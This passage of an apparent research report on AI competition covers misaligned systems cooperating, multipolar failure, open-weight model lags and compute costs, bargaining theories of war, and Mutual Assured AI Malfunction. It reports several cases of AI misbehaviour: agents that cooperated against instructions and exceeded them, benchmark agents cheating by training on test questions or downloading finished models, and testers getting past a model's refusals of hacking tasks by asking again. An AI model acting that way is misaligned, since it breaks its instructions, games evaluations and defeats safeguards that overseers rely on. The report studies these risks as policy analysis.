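If Christiano's assumption held and the four developers' systems were equally powerful, a single misaligned system would gain about a quarter of the influence over the future. That would be a serious but partial loss. The assumption therefore gives some reason to prefer a near-tie to a race in which the careless developer is far ahead. Christiano offered it as a premise for other arguments and did not claim to have proved it.

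In the comments on Christiano's post, Wei Dai objected that people may be unable to copy a complicated strategy they don't understand. An AI system that defers to its users would also defer to their mistakes, which an unaligned rival could exploit. Christiano answered that users would not have to choose the strategy themselves. They could want something as general as gaining influence for later use and leave the details to the AI. But he agreed that people might hand over resources to an unaligned system because doing so seemed like a good idea at the time.

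The problem is more serious if attack is easier than defence. Chan and colleagues think defence might keep pace in computer security, where AI can speed up both sides. They are less hopeful about biology, because a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each recipient. Even if three well-behaved systems could design a virus as quickly as a bad one, that ability would not protect anyone.

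Suppose that stopping an attack takes k times the resources needed to carry it out. Among four equally powerful AI systems, three well-behaved ones could then restrain a single bad one only if k were below 3. If two were bad and worked together, the other two could restrain them only if k were below 1, meaning that defence took fewer resources than attack. Experts disagree about whether advanced AI will favour attack or defence. Rendall and colleagues cite warnings that it could help attackers invent biological weapons, but also the political scientist James Fearon's argument that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence.

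Misaligned systems might well work together. In the AI Futures Project's scenario of a close race, the Chinese company's misaligned system merges with the stolen copy of Agent-4 instead of opposing it. The scenario is fictional, but in July OpenAI's agents cooperated when they were supposed to be working separately. Shared flaws would add to this danger by making it more likely that several systems are misaligned at once, which would leave fewer to restrain them.

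### Failures between acceptable systems

The AI researcher Andrew Critch argued in a 2021 essay, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, that disaster could occur even if every AI system seemed acceptable on its own. In one of his stories, competing companies adopt AI tools that gradually take over their management. The most automated companies grow fastest and increasingly trade with one another, until people can no longer understand or steer the economy. Industry eventually uses up or destroys things people need to survive, such as clean water and breathable air.

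Each tool in the story does roughly what its company wants, which is to produce more. A company that held back would lose business to one that didn't, so fixing one company's AI would not prevent the disaster. None of Hirshleifer's three rules describes this situation, because under all three the result is good when every contribution is high.

One objection is that the companies' owners also need air and water, so AI systems that really served them would warn them of the danger and help them negotiate limits on production. This might work, but the owners would still have to reach an agreement and enforce it, and each company would gain by breaking it. Critch's argument is therefore stronger when AI systems serve the narrow aims of their companies than when they help people cooperate.

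The Hugging Face incident is only a partial example of this kind of failure. The agents' cooperation was important, and OpenAI might have missed it by testing one agent at a time. But the agents also exceeded their instructions, so they were not individually acceptable. To look for the failures Critch describes, developers would have to test their systems together with their rivals' systems. Such tests would matter more in a near-tie than under a single leader, because several companies' systems would be powerful enough to shape the economy at once.

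## How soon would open-weight models follow, and what would that change?

If a developer published the weights of a model that could automate AI research, the number of organisations near the threshold could rise from a handful to dozens. The best open-weight models have recently trailed the best closed ones by two to eight months, depending on the test. Those figures exclude models that companies have not released.

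### The lag behind released models

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It used its own capabilities index, which combines results from many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch took the highest-scoring open model available and measured the lag as the time since the best closed model was last not significantly better than it.

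This test is generous to open models. The researchers resampled the benchmark results and counted an open model as caught up if it beat the older closed model in at least 5 percent of the samples. When they required the open model to have a higher score outright, the average lag rose to six months. For example, Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it was released on 20 April, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 the previous November, so Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind by the stricter test.

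The average gap in score was eight points (90 percent interval 7 to 11), about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier estimate by Epoch AI, covering January 2023 to October 2025, put the lag at three months and about seven points, so the gap seemed to be widening slightly. But by 1 September 2026 it was down to five points, according to Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026).

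The machine-learning researcher Raschka (2026) gives the newest figures in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, using a different index. When Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, the model matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December no better open model had appeared, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The 64-day figure is the lag on the day of a release, so it isn't comparable with Epoch AI's four-month average, which includes the waits between releases.

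Government testers tend to find longer lags. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged Z.ai's GLM-5.2 about level with a model OpenAI had released six months earlier. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* describes a similar test of another Chinese model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimate the lag only for hacking.

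| Estimate | Open models compared | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Best available each day | General | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best available each day | General | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| Digital Watch, on tests in April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | 6 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
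| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 2 months at release, 3 by 3 December |

Estimates of the lag vary partly because open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them harder for the public ones. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on CAISI's private software-engineering test. The longer estimates are probably closer to the truth for AI research, because it is so unlike a public benchmark.

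### The lag behind private models

All these estimates measure the lag from the release of a closed model, but the lag that matters for automated research starts when the leader's own researchers get the model.

The lag for Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, depends heavily on whether it is counted from the closed model's release or its completion. Amazon published Ergo's weights on 1 December, 175 days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the first closed model to reach Ergo's score. If Anthropic finished the underlying model in mid-February, as Cloutier and colleagues suppose, the lag from completion was about 289 days.

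Open-weight developers also have private models. Moonshot was serving Kimi K3.1 Pro to customers in late October, nearly two weeks before it published the weights, so the company may be closer to Anthropic than the release dates suggest. Anyone who has to wait for the weights still faces the full delay.

### How good are open models at AI research?

*PostTrainBench* directly tests an agent's ability to do one part of AI research, improving language models with further training. The agent trains four models, and the test scores the results on seven benchmarks. In July, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) reported scores on this test and on MLS Bench Lite, another machine-learning benchmark.

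| Model | Weights | PostTrainBench | MLS Bench Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | 41.4 | 49.9 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 36.6 | 48.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | 34.6 | 46.2 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 34.3 | 40.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 34.1 | 42.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 28.4 | 35.5 |

Kimi K3 came second on both tests, which suggests that open models are no further behind in this kind of work than in general. The exact order means little, because Fable 5's score on PostTrainBench varies between sources by more than its lead over Kimi K3. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* gives it only 30.7 percent, more than ten points below Moonshot's figure. Moonshot also ran the models with different supporting software, and when Fable 5 refused a request, the weaker Opus 4.8 answered instead.

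Even the best scores leave plenty of room for improvement. In the original study, *PostTrainBench*, the best agent scored 23.2 percent, while the versions tuned by the models' developers scored 51.1 percent. Some agents also cheated by training on the test questions or downloading a finished model instead of training their own. The test covers well-defined engineering, so its scores are weak evidence of whether a model can choose a good research direction.

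Moonshot already uses its models to build their successors. Late in Kimi K3's development, an early version did most of the team's work optimising kernels, the low-level programs that run on AI chips. In Moonshot's tests, which gave each model up to 24 hours to speed up four kernels, Kimi K3 was competitive with Fable 5 and well ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol. Faster kernels get more out of the same hardware, so a small part of the feedback loop is already working, though people still set the goals.

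These scores are from July. Kimi K3.1 Pro, released since then, uses the same base as Kimi K3 with much more reinforcement learning (Maier 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*), so it is probably better at these tasks. Anthropic and OpenAI have also released stronger models since July.

### Weights are not a research programme

A developer that automates its research has private training data, software for running and checking agents, records of failed experiments and a great deal of computing power, none of which a newcomer gets by downloading the model's weights. Even running the model takes some care. Moonshot warns that Kimi K3's output can become "highly unstable" if the surrounding software doesn't pass all of the model's earlier reasoning back to it.

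A newcomer would need a lot of hardware to run 5,000 research agents on a model like Kimi K3. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters stored at about four bits each, so the weights alone take up 1.4 terabytes. Moonshot recommends running it on at least 64 linked AI chips.

The agents' thinking is fairly cheap. Chan and colleagues assume 500,000 tokens per researcher per day. At that rate, 5,000 agents would generate 2.5 billion tokens a day, one four-thousandth of the paper's estimate of what OpenAI's hardware can produce. That would cost $37,500 a day at Moonshot's price of $15 per million tokens. Agents also reread long files and records, which adds to the cost. AISI estimates that a hacking exercise using 100 million tokens in total cost about $46 with GLM-5.2. If each agent used that many tokens every day, the total would be $230,000 a day.

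Experiments cost far more. If each agent had eight chips for its experiments, the programme would need 40,000 chips. At an assumed rent of $3 per chip-hour, the chips would cost about $2.9 million a day, or a little over $1 billion a year.

Even 40,000 chips would be too few for frequent experiments at the largest scale. If each chip sustains 400 trillion operations per second, all 40,000 can do about 1.4 × 10²⁴ operations a day. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek V4 Pro took 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations to train, which would occupy all the chips for a week. Epoch's more speculative estimate for xAI's Grok 4 is 5 × 10²⁶, which would occupy them for a year. An experiment at 1 percent of Grok 4's scale would take three and a half days, so the 5,000 agents would have to share about 100 such experiments a year.

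Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and the leading AI companies each have far more than 40,000 advanced chips. The largest Chinese technology companies probably do too, and a few national supercomputers are around that size. Other rich companies and governments could try to rent that many chips, but Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the supply of computing power. Latecomers might find little left to rent when they most wanted it. Anthropic cites an estimate that if the US tightened its export controls, it would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector.

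A start-up or university could still run a smaller programme. A hundred agents with one chip each would cost about $12,000 a day on the same assumptions. Whether they could discover much depends on how well small experiments predict what works in large models, which is one of the main unknowns about the intelligence explosion.

### Four months during a takeoff

If the leader's research runs at ten times today's pace from the day it crosses the threshold, a four-month lag gives it 40 months of present-day progress before an equivalent open model appears. With the six-month lag from Epoch AI's stricter test, it would make 60 months of progress. If its pace instead rose steadily from today's level to ten times that over the four months, it would make 22 months of progress.

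The newcomers would then start to accelerate too, probably with less computing power. Suppose they progress at five times today's pace while the leader continues at ten times. Eight months after the leader crossed the threshold, it would have made 80 months of progress at today's pace, and the newcomers 20. The leader would have reached the 20-month mark six months earlier, so the lag would have grown from four months to six.

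An open release in these circumstances would do little to help anyone catch the leader. But it would give many organisations a system that can do AI research, and the abilities that come with it, when most of society had barely begun to adapt.

### What could shorten or lengthen the lag

Distillation and published methods help open developers follow closely, and open releases from American companies with plenty of chips, such as Amazon, could also shorten the lag. Mozilla estimated a lag of about 4.4 months from METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete. In that data, task length doubled every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. That extrapolation is fragile because the record is short, and Epoch AI's two general estimates point the other way.

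The larger threat to openness may be that developers stop releasing their best models. Anthropic wrote in May that Chinese companies seemed to be starting to do this. Epoch AI's data offer some support, since they list Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus as available only through the company's own service. Moonshot still releases its flagship models, and Chinese leaders have encouraged the practice. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that Xi Jinping called for "open source, collaboration and sharing" at a conference in Shanghai in 2026. But a company whose model could automate AI research would have much more to lose by releasing its weights, and Beijing might also become less supportive of open release.

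Safety concerns are already delaying some releases. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 because of the risk of hacking, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Laws could add further delays. Mozilla says Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and declined to impose one. An American ban would stop companies like Amazon from publishing weights but have much less effect on Chinese developers, whose models currently lead.

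### For and against releasing the weights

Supporters of openness worry about a company or state that no other can match. If only a few developers can run automated researchers, everyone else depends on their goodwill and can't easily test their claims. Open weights would let other governments and companies do their own research and build their own defences. AISI points out that users can run an open model without sending data to its developer, and that the developer can't later change it or take it away. Some safety research also requires access to the weights.

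That permanence is also the main argument against release. Anthropic could restrict access to Fable 5 when Washington placed it under export controls, but nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. Users can also remove a model's safeguards, though they may not need to. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again. Kimi K3 helped with attacks without objecting, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Where safety depends on the most careless actor, each new user increases the danger.

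The costs make this worse, because causing harm can be far cheaper than checking a leader that has automated its research. Such a check might take a programme costing a billion dollars a year, which only large companies and governments can afford. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test in which GLM-5.3 studied Firefox security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases of the browser for roughly $1,000 each. Releasing an open-weight model at the threshold would therefore probably give many more people the means to do damage than the means to restrain a leader. The case for release is strongest if a single developer is far ahead and abusing its position, because even a weak check might then be worth the risk.

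Developers can try to reduce the danger before they publish a model's weights. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that Moonshot removed hacking data from the model's training. This may be harder to undo than training a model to refuse, which people with the weights can often reverse easily. But a model that can do AI research could help its users retrain it, so removing dangerous skills may work less well at the threshold than it does now.

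Delaying the release of open weights would give defenders time to use stronger closed models to find and fix flaws. The delay helps only if defenders can access those closed models and the fixes reach users before the weights are released.

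## Does near-parity between states make war more likely?

A near-tie between rival states carries a risk of war that a near-tie between companies does not. Political scientists have debated since the 1950s whether parity, or rough equality of power, makes war more or less likely. Their theories concern power in general, including armies, industry and population, so they apply to AI only as far as AI changes that power.

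### Balance, transition and decline

According to balance-of-power theory, which Organski and Kugler describe and then reject in *The War Ledger* (1981), equal power between states keeps the peace. In this theory, every great power wants more power, so a state that becomes much stronger than its neighbours will attack them. Weaker states therefore form alliances until neither side can overwhelm the other. They rely on alliances because the theory assumes that a state can do little to increase its own strength.

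Organski had proposed an alternative, power transition theory, in 1958. He described the world's states as a pyramid with one dominant state at the top. That state and its supporters set up the international order and take most of the benefits. Countries that grow powerful later had no part in designing the order and may resent their share of the benefits. According to the theory, war is most likely when a dissatisfied country catches up with the dominant state, and the challenger is likely to start it. War is least likely when the dominant state is far ahead.

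In *The Origins of Major War* (2000), the political scientist Dale Copeland argues that dominant military powers, rather than rising ones, start major wars when they expect a steep and lasting decline. A leading example is Germany in 1914, which had a very strong army but feared Russia's growth. Copeland thinks that when there are several great powers, a declining state will attack only if it is clearly stronger than each of the others, but that when there are only two, it may attack even if the other is its equal.

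These theories imply different dangers for the United States and China. Balance-of-power theorists would worry if either country pulled well ahead, while power transition theorists would worry if China drew level and still resented an American-led order. On Copeland's theory, the danger would come from the United States if its leaders came to expect a steep decline.

### Why states fight when a deal would be cheaper

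War is hard to explain because it destroys value that the states could have divided between them. Suppose two states each have a 50 percent chance of winning a war over some prize, and the war would destroy a fifth of the prize's value. Each can expect 40 percent of the original value from fighting (0.5 × 0.8), so both would do better with any peaceful division that gives each more than 40 percent. If one state had a 90 percent chance of winning, it could expect 72 percent from war and its opponent 8 percent. Both would prefer to war any division that gave the stronger state between 72 and 92 percent. In both cases the range of acceptable deals is 20 points wide, so neither parity nor imbalance explains why the states would fail to agree.

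*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives two main reasons why rational states might fail to reach a settlement that both would prefer to war. The first is that each side has private information about its strength and resolve, and an incentive to mislead the other. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan. Japan's chief of staff put Japan's chances at 50 percent if it attacked immediately. Japanese intelligence had found Russia's weaknesses, but Japan could not explain its confidence to the Russians without giving away its plans.

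The second reason is a commitment problem. A state whose power is growing may promise to make few demands later, but no authority can hold it to that promise. In Fearon's model, the declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, not because it expects the rival to invade one day.

Powell (2006) derives a condition under which this problem leads to war. Let p be the rising state's chance of winning now, Δ how much that chance is about to grow, and d the share of the prize a war would destroy.

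1. If the declining state fights now, it can expect (1 − p)(1 − d).
2. If it waits, the rising state will later insist on at least what it could then win by fighting, which is (p + Δ)(1 − d). The declining state can keep at most the rest, 1 − (p + Δ)(1 − d).
3. Fighting now is better when (1 − p)(1 − d) is larger than 1 − (p + Δ)(1 − d), which simplifies to Δ(1 − d) > d.

The condition assumes that power shifts in a single step and that both states care about the future almost as much as the present. It does not include the starting balance, p, so it makes no difference whether the states begin as equals. If war destroys a fifth of the prize, the condition holds only when the rising state's chance of winning grows by more than 25 percentage points.

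| Case, with d = 20% | Rising state's chance of winning | Declining state's share if it fights now | Its largest share if it waits | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A weak state rises to parity | From 10% to 50% | 72% | 60% | War |
| A near-equal state overtakes | From 45% to 60% | 44% | 52% | Peace |

In the top row, war begins while the declining state still has a 90% chance of winning, as Copeland's theory would suggest. In the bottom row, the rising state overtakes its rival, which power transition theory treats as the dangerous moment, but the shift in power is too small to be worth a war.

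Speed matters because a rising state can use the time while it is still weak to make concessions that prevent war. Suppose the rise from 10 to 50 percent happens in equal yearly steps, and both states value each year's benefits 10 percent less than the previous year's. The rising state could give its rival the whole prize until the rise is complete. In the model, these concessions are slightly too small to prevent war if the rise takes three years, and just large enough if it takes four. A shift that took a few months would leave very little time for concessions.

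Some prizes seem impossible to share, and a decisive strategic advantage may be one of them, since only one state can dominate all the others. Powell argues that this does not explain war either. The two states could draw lots, giving each the same odds it would have in a war, and avoid the destruction. But the loser might refuse to accept the result, which is again a commitment problem.

The bargaining theory also does not easily explain some important wars. Monteiro and Debs (2018) point out in *An Economic Theory of War* that the theory predicts rising states will keep the peace, because their position improves with time. Yet Germany and Japan, which they describe as weak but rising, fought in the Second World War. Fearon himself doubts that fear of decline was enough to cause the First World War. German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down, but their fear of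 Russia's growth made them more willing to risk war.

### Equality and overtaking in the historical record

Organski and Kugler tested their theory on the strongest powers between 1860 and 1975. They had only 20 cases, each a pair of rivals over a period of about 20 years. The four unequal pairs did not fight, and neither did the six equal pairs in which neither state overtook the other. One state overtook the other in the remaining ten cases, and five of those pairs went to war.

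Houweling and Siccama (1988), in *Power Transitions as a Cause of War*, had serious objections to Organski and Kugler's test and repeated it with different data and a method they considered more suitable. They still found a link between overtaking and war that was statistically significant at the 5 percent level. The link held for all the major powers, whereas Organski and Kugler had found it only among the strongest. Houweling and Siccama (1992), in *Escalation to world war*, report the numbers behind the result for 1816 to 1975. They treat two states as equal if their shares of the major powers' total capabilities differ by no more than 20 percent.

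| Relation between the two states | Pairs at war, all major powers | Pairs at war, three or four strongest |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal | 17 of 75 (23%) | 2 of 12 (17%) |
| Equal, neither overtakes | 4 of 18 (22%) | 1 of 7 (14%) |
| One overtakes the other | 12 of 26 (46%) | 8 of 17 (47%) |

Stable equality was about as safe as inequality, which counts against the view that parity itself deters war and the view that it provokes war. War was about twice as common when one state overtook another. This fits the bargaining theory's emphasis on changes in power, but it is not a direct test, because the table does not separate fast changes from slow ones or show which changes leaders expected. There is more direct evidence in a post about teaching the theory, published on the political science blog Duck of Minerva. It mentions that wars between 1816 and 2001 were more frequent when measurable signs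 pointed to a large future shift in power between two states.

In power transition theory, the challenger must also be dissatisfied, which is difficult to measure. Lemke and Werner, in *Power parity, commitment to change, and war* (1996), used unusually large military build-ups as a sign of dissatisfaction. They found that war became significantly more likely at parity, and also when the challenger's build-up exceeded the dominant state's. But a state may also arm because it expects a war, so a build-up is an ambiguous sign. Lemke (2002) extended the theory to Africa, the Far East, the Middle East and South America. Parity and dissatisfaction were associated with war in all four regions, but more strongly in some than in others.

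Studies of a wider range of countries make parity look less important. Stuart Bremer's 1992 article *Dangerous Dyads* examined all pairs of states from 1816 to 1965. The lack of an overwhelmingly stronger side ranked only fifth among the conditions associated with war, behind a shared border and the lack of an alliance, an advanced economy and democracy, in that order. The United States and China do not share a border, so the condition most strongly associated with war does not apply to them.

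The best-known figure comes from the political scientist Graham Allison. In *Destined for War* (2017), he identified 16 cases over 500 years in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and found that 12 ended in war. He called the danger "Thucydides's Trap", after the Greek historian who blamed the Peloponnesian War on the rise of Athens and the fear this caused in Sparta.

### How far to trust the record

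Twelve wars in 16 cases is a rate of 75 percent, but this is not a sound estimate of the chance of a war between the United States and China. Allison chose the cases by judgement, and historians are more likely to remember a rivalry that ended in war than one that faded away. He also applies the idea of a rising power overtaking a ruling one loosely, since he includes Japan's challenge to the United States before 1941, when the American economy was several times larger. The cases are not independent either, because Germany is the rising power in four of them.

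The statistical studies have a similar problem, because a single world war can add several pairs of warring states to the data. Removing one such war could considerably change the results in the column for the strongest powers.

Power is also hard to measure. Houweling and Siccama used capability scores taken at five-year intervals. If a war occurred in the same period of roughly 20 years as an overtaking, they counted it as a possible response. They also treated a state that joined the list of major powers with a higher score than an existing member as having overtaken that member. China did this in 1950, although its population and army were already large before then. Standard measures of power also rely on quantities such as steel output and the number of soldiers, so they would probably miss a sudden advance in software.

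Nuclear weapons are the strongest reason for caution about the older cases. On Allison's list, 12 of the 14 rivalries before 1945 ended in war, but neither of the two after 1945 did. Houweling and Siccama found six instances in which one of the strongest states went through a power transition without fighting another. Three of the six were the United States, the Soviet Union and China between 1966 and 1975, all in relationships of nuclear deterrence. Organski and Kugler, however, argued that nuclear arsenals matter less than people usually assume.

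Powell's condition gives a reason to think the weapons do matter. If a war would destroy half or more of what the states are fighting over, the required shift, d/(1 − d), is at least 100 percentage points. A state's chance of winning can't rise by more than that, so the model never predicts a deliberate preventive war that destructive. But states sometimes risk nuclear war without choosing to fight one. Rendall and colleagues think that the United States or China might take that risk to stop a rival from gaining a decisive strategic advantage, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis.

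### What AI would shift

In Powell's formula, p is a state's chance of winning a war, which depends only partly on the abilities of its AI models. Two states can therefore be nearly tied in AI but have very unequal military power. In 1961, for example, the Soviet Union and the United States were nearly tied in human spaceflight, but the Soviet Union was well behind in ICBMs. Today the United States has several times as many nuclear warheads as China, and it still would on the day both countries automated AI research.

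Automation could change the military balance later, through cyberattacks, better weapons or faster economic growth. The largest change would come if AI let one state find the other's submarines and mobile missiles, or build an impenetrable missile defence. Either would make the attacker more likely to win and reduce the damage it expected to suffer, so Δ would rise and d would fall. But if Fearon is right that countermeasures could still protect nuclear forces, an intelligence explosion might enormously change the balance of wealth and technology without making a nuclear war worth fighting.

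Relative AI capability could shift very fast. In Gan's scenario, a rival that stays three months behind goes from almost level to far behind within 15 months. Governments would need longer to turn a lead in AI into military power, except perhaps in cyber operations, which need little manufacturing. Even so, the states would probably have much less time to negotiate than in the 20-year periods of the historical studies.

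Alliances might also be too slow to restore a balance. When a country's power grows gradually, its neighbours have years to form a coalition against it. If one state's AI research accelerates within months, its advantage may be large before the others agree on how to respond. New allies would also do little to close the gap unless they brought scarce resources, such as advanced chips or the factories that make them.

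### Expecting to fall behind

Two states that are equal today can still have a reason to fight if one expects to fall far behind. Suppose each has a 50 percent chance of winning a limited war that would destroy a fifth of the prize, and whichever pulls ahead in AI will raise its chance to 90 percent. As long as each thinks it is as likely as the other to pull ahead, attacking makes little sense, because fighting is worth 40 percent of the prize to each and waiting is worth about 50 percent on average.

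If one state then learns that it is losing the race, fighting is still worth 40 percent to it, but waiting is worth at most 28 percent. By this arithmetic it should attack at once, even though the two militaries are still equal and the gap in AI may be only a few weeks. If the state is unsure, some credible offer could still make waiting worthwhile until it is about 81 percent confident of losing. The example leaves out the risk that a limited war would turn nuclear, which would make attacking much less attractive.

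In this example the attacker is the follower, like the runner-up teams in Intelligence Rising that attacked to stop the leader from finishing. The roles reverse if the follower is catching up. A leader that discovers its rival has stolen its best model may see its advantage disappearing and act while it is still ahead. To tell which situation they are in, governments would need to know not only how close they are now, but also whether the gap is growing and how much military power a larger gap would bring.

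*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's theory to argue that private information and especially commitment problems create a significant risk of war before one state develops superintelligence. The argument is convincing if leaders expect the winner to be able to disarm the loser. It is weaker if both sides expect their nuclear forces to survive, because the loser could still deter an attack and the winner would have less to gain.

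### Could either side see the shift?

A government can act on an expected loss of power only if it sees the loss coming. Houweling and Siccama say they know of no study of how leaders experienced past power transitions, so the statistics don't show whether fear of decline was the cause. For AI, Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction while they have no experience of it. This would make policymakers slow to deal with the dangers of AI but also make a preventive war less likely. Rendall and colleagues think the risk of such a war would grow if it became evident that a rival's leading systems were undergoing an intelligence explosion.

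Secrecy could hide a real shift, but it could also lead leaders to imagine one, as in the missile-gap scare. Rendall and colleagues note that nobody can count AI capability as they would planes or missiles. Two governments could look at the same data centres and draw opposite conclusions about which was gaining an advantage.

This kind of uncertainty is probably most dangerous when the states are close in strength. If one is overwhelmingly stronger, both can usually guess who would win, but if they are nearly equal, each may believe it has the advantage, as Russian leaders did in 1904, and demand more than the other will accept. Secret hacking would make this worse, because a state might enter a confrontation without knowing its rival had already compromised its systems. Parity could therefore contribute to a war through misjudgement even if neither side expected its power to change.

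If a near-tie lasted for years, the cost of maintaining it might become another motive for war. Powell shows that a state may prefer one war to paying for deterrence indefinitely. In 1953 President Eisenhower worried about this in a letter to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles. He feared that the cost of staying permanently ready to do more damage to the Soviet Union than it could do to the United States would eventually drive the country to war or to some form of dictatorship. He didn't start a war, and the United States paid for deterrence for decades. Two states that had to keep buying chips to stay level would face a similar expense, though faster economic growth from AI might help them afford it.

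The state that expects to pull ahead also has a reason to reduce the danger of war, since it could be attacked. Fearon points out that a rising state may gain by limiting or giving away some of its new strength. European powers sometimes did this when they let rivals take territory to balance their own conquests. A leader in AI could offer its rival chips, access to its models or a share of the economic gains. Models are easier to share than territory because the leader keeps its own copy. But the rival would have to believe that the leader was not holding back a better model, which would be hard to prove while developers keep their strongest systems private.

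## Would near-tied AI powers attack, sabotage or deter one another?

A state that expects to fall behind in AI could attack its rival's AI projects without starting a full-scale war. It might hack a developer, spoil a training run or bomb a data centre. In the best-known account of this possibility, the threat of such attacks is enough to keep both sides from racing ahead.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

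*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that if a state tried to reach superintelligence alone, rival major powers would disable its project before it was complete. They reason that if the state lost control of its AI, everyone would be in danger, and if it kept control, it could dominate everyone else. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang now leads AI at Meta.

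Their example of an escalation ladder has five steps:

1. Espionage, such as reading a developer's internal messages or hacking its employees' phones.
2. Covert sabotage, such as stealing a model's weights, degrading a training run or making chips fail more often.
3. Open cyberattacks, such as deleting code or attacking a data centre or its power plant.
4. Physical strikes on data centres or power plants.
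5. Broader hostilities, including attacks on many data centres at once and threats to targets unrelated to AI.

Hendrycks and his co-authors expect restraint because a government has little reason to pay for a project that a rival will wreck. They think attackers have the advantage. Nobody can yet defend a large above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles, and building one underground could take three to five times as long, while insiders and hackers could still damage it. They think a stalemate that delays superintelligence is likely. To keep it stable, they want each side to make clear how it would escalate, build data centres far from cities and agree not to fortify them. They compare this last measure to the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences so that both superpowers stayed vulnerable.

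*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that the most important activity to deter is fully automated AI research, which it calls an "intelligence recursion". A country would therefore provoke an attack at roughly the point where it automates AI research, and two near-tied countries would reach that point at about the same time.

### Would a government know when to act?

Developers automate their research gradually, so rivals see no signal as unmistakable as a nuclear launch. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, warn that a state could advance in steps too small to justify an attack. For example, Claude's share of Anthropic's research rose sharply during 2026, but no single day would have stood out to a foreign government.

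In *Refining MAIM*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis adds that even developers can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do. A model trained for ordinary programming may also turn out to be better at AI research, and it can keep improving after its main training run. A foreign government would have to judge all this from a distance. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) likewise argues that countries would find it harder to observe one another's progress than Hendrycks and his co-authors acknowledge.

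Abecassis also says the proposal is circular. Hendrycks and his co-authors say the threat of attack would give states the leverage to demand inspections. But without inspections, a government can't tell when its rival has crossed the line, so it can't make a convincing threat.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that a huge fleet of AI systems designing its own successors is a clear enough line. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. American generals have indicated that they might respond to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and rivals seem unwilling to test the threshold. A small act of sabotage could also warn the other side that it had gone too far.

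The comparison with cyberattacks only partly answers the objection. If a cyberattack blacked out a country, everyone would know, and only the response would be uncertain, but a company could automate its research without any visible change outside its offices. Foreign spies may still see much more than the public does, because security at most AI companies is remarkably lax, according to Hendrycks and Khoja.

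Abecassis also notes that an intelligence explosion might be over before a rival could identify it and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections say it will take months or years. Lifland's probabilities for the whole period starting from the automated coder broadly support them, but in *AI 2027* the last stage, after the superhuman AI researcher, takes only about four months. A government that needed two months to confirm what was happening and two more to decide what to do would be too late.

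In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr repeats a warning from an earlier critique he wrote with his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller. They feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity because neither would know when the critical moment had come. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but say this is true of any race to superintelligence, whether or not governments adopt their proposals.

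### Would sabotage stop the project?

Abecassis expects sabotage to cause delays rather than stop a project. Developers monitor their training runs closely and can return to an earlier saved version if something goes wrong. Even the Stuxnet computer worm, which damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have affected. Wildeford and Delaney add that a country could rebuild its data centres, move training elsewhere or spread it across many sites. Mazarr and his colleagues doubt that the United States or China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons.

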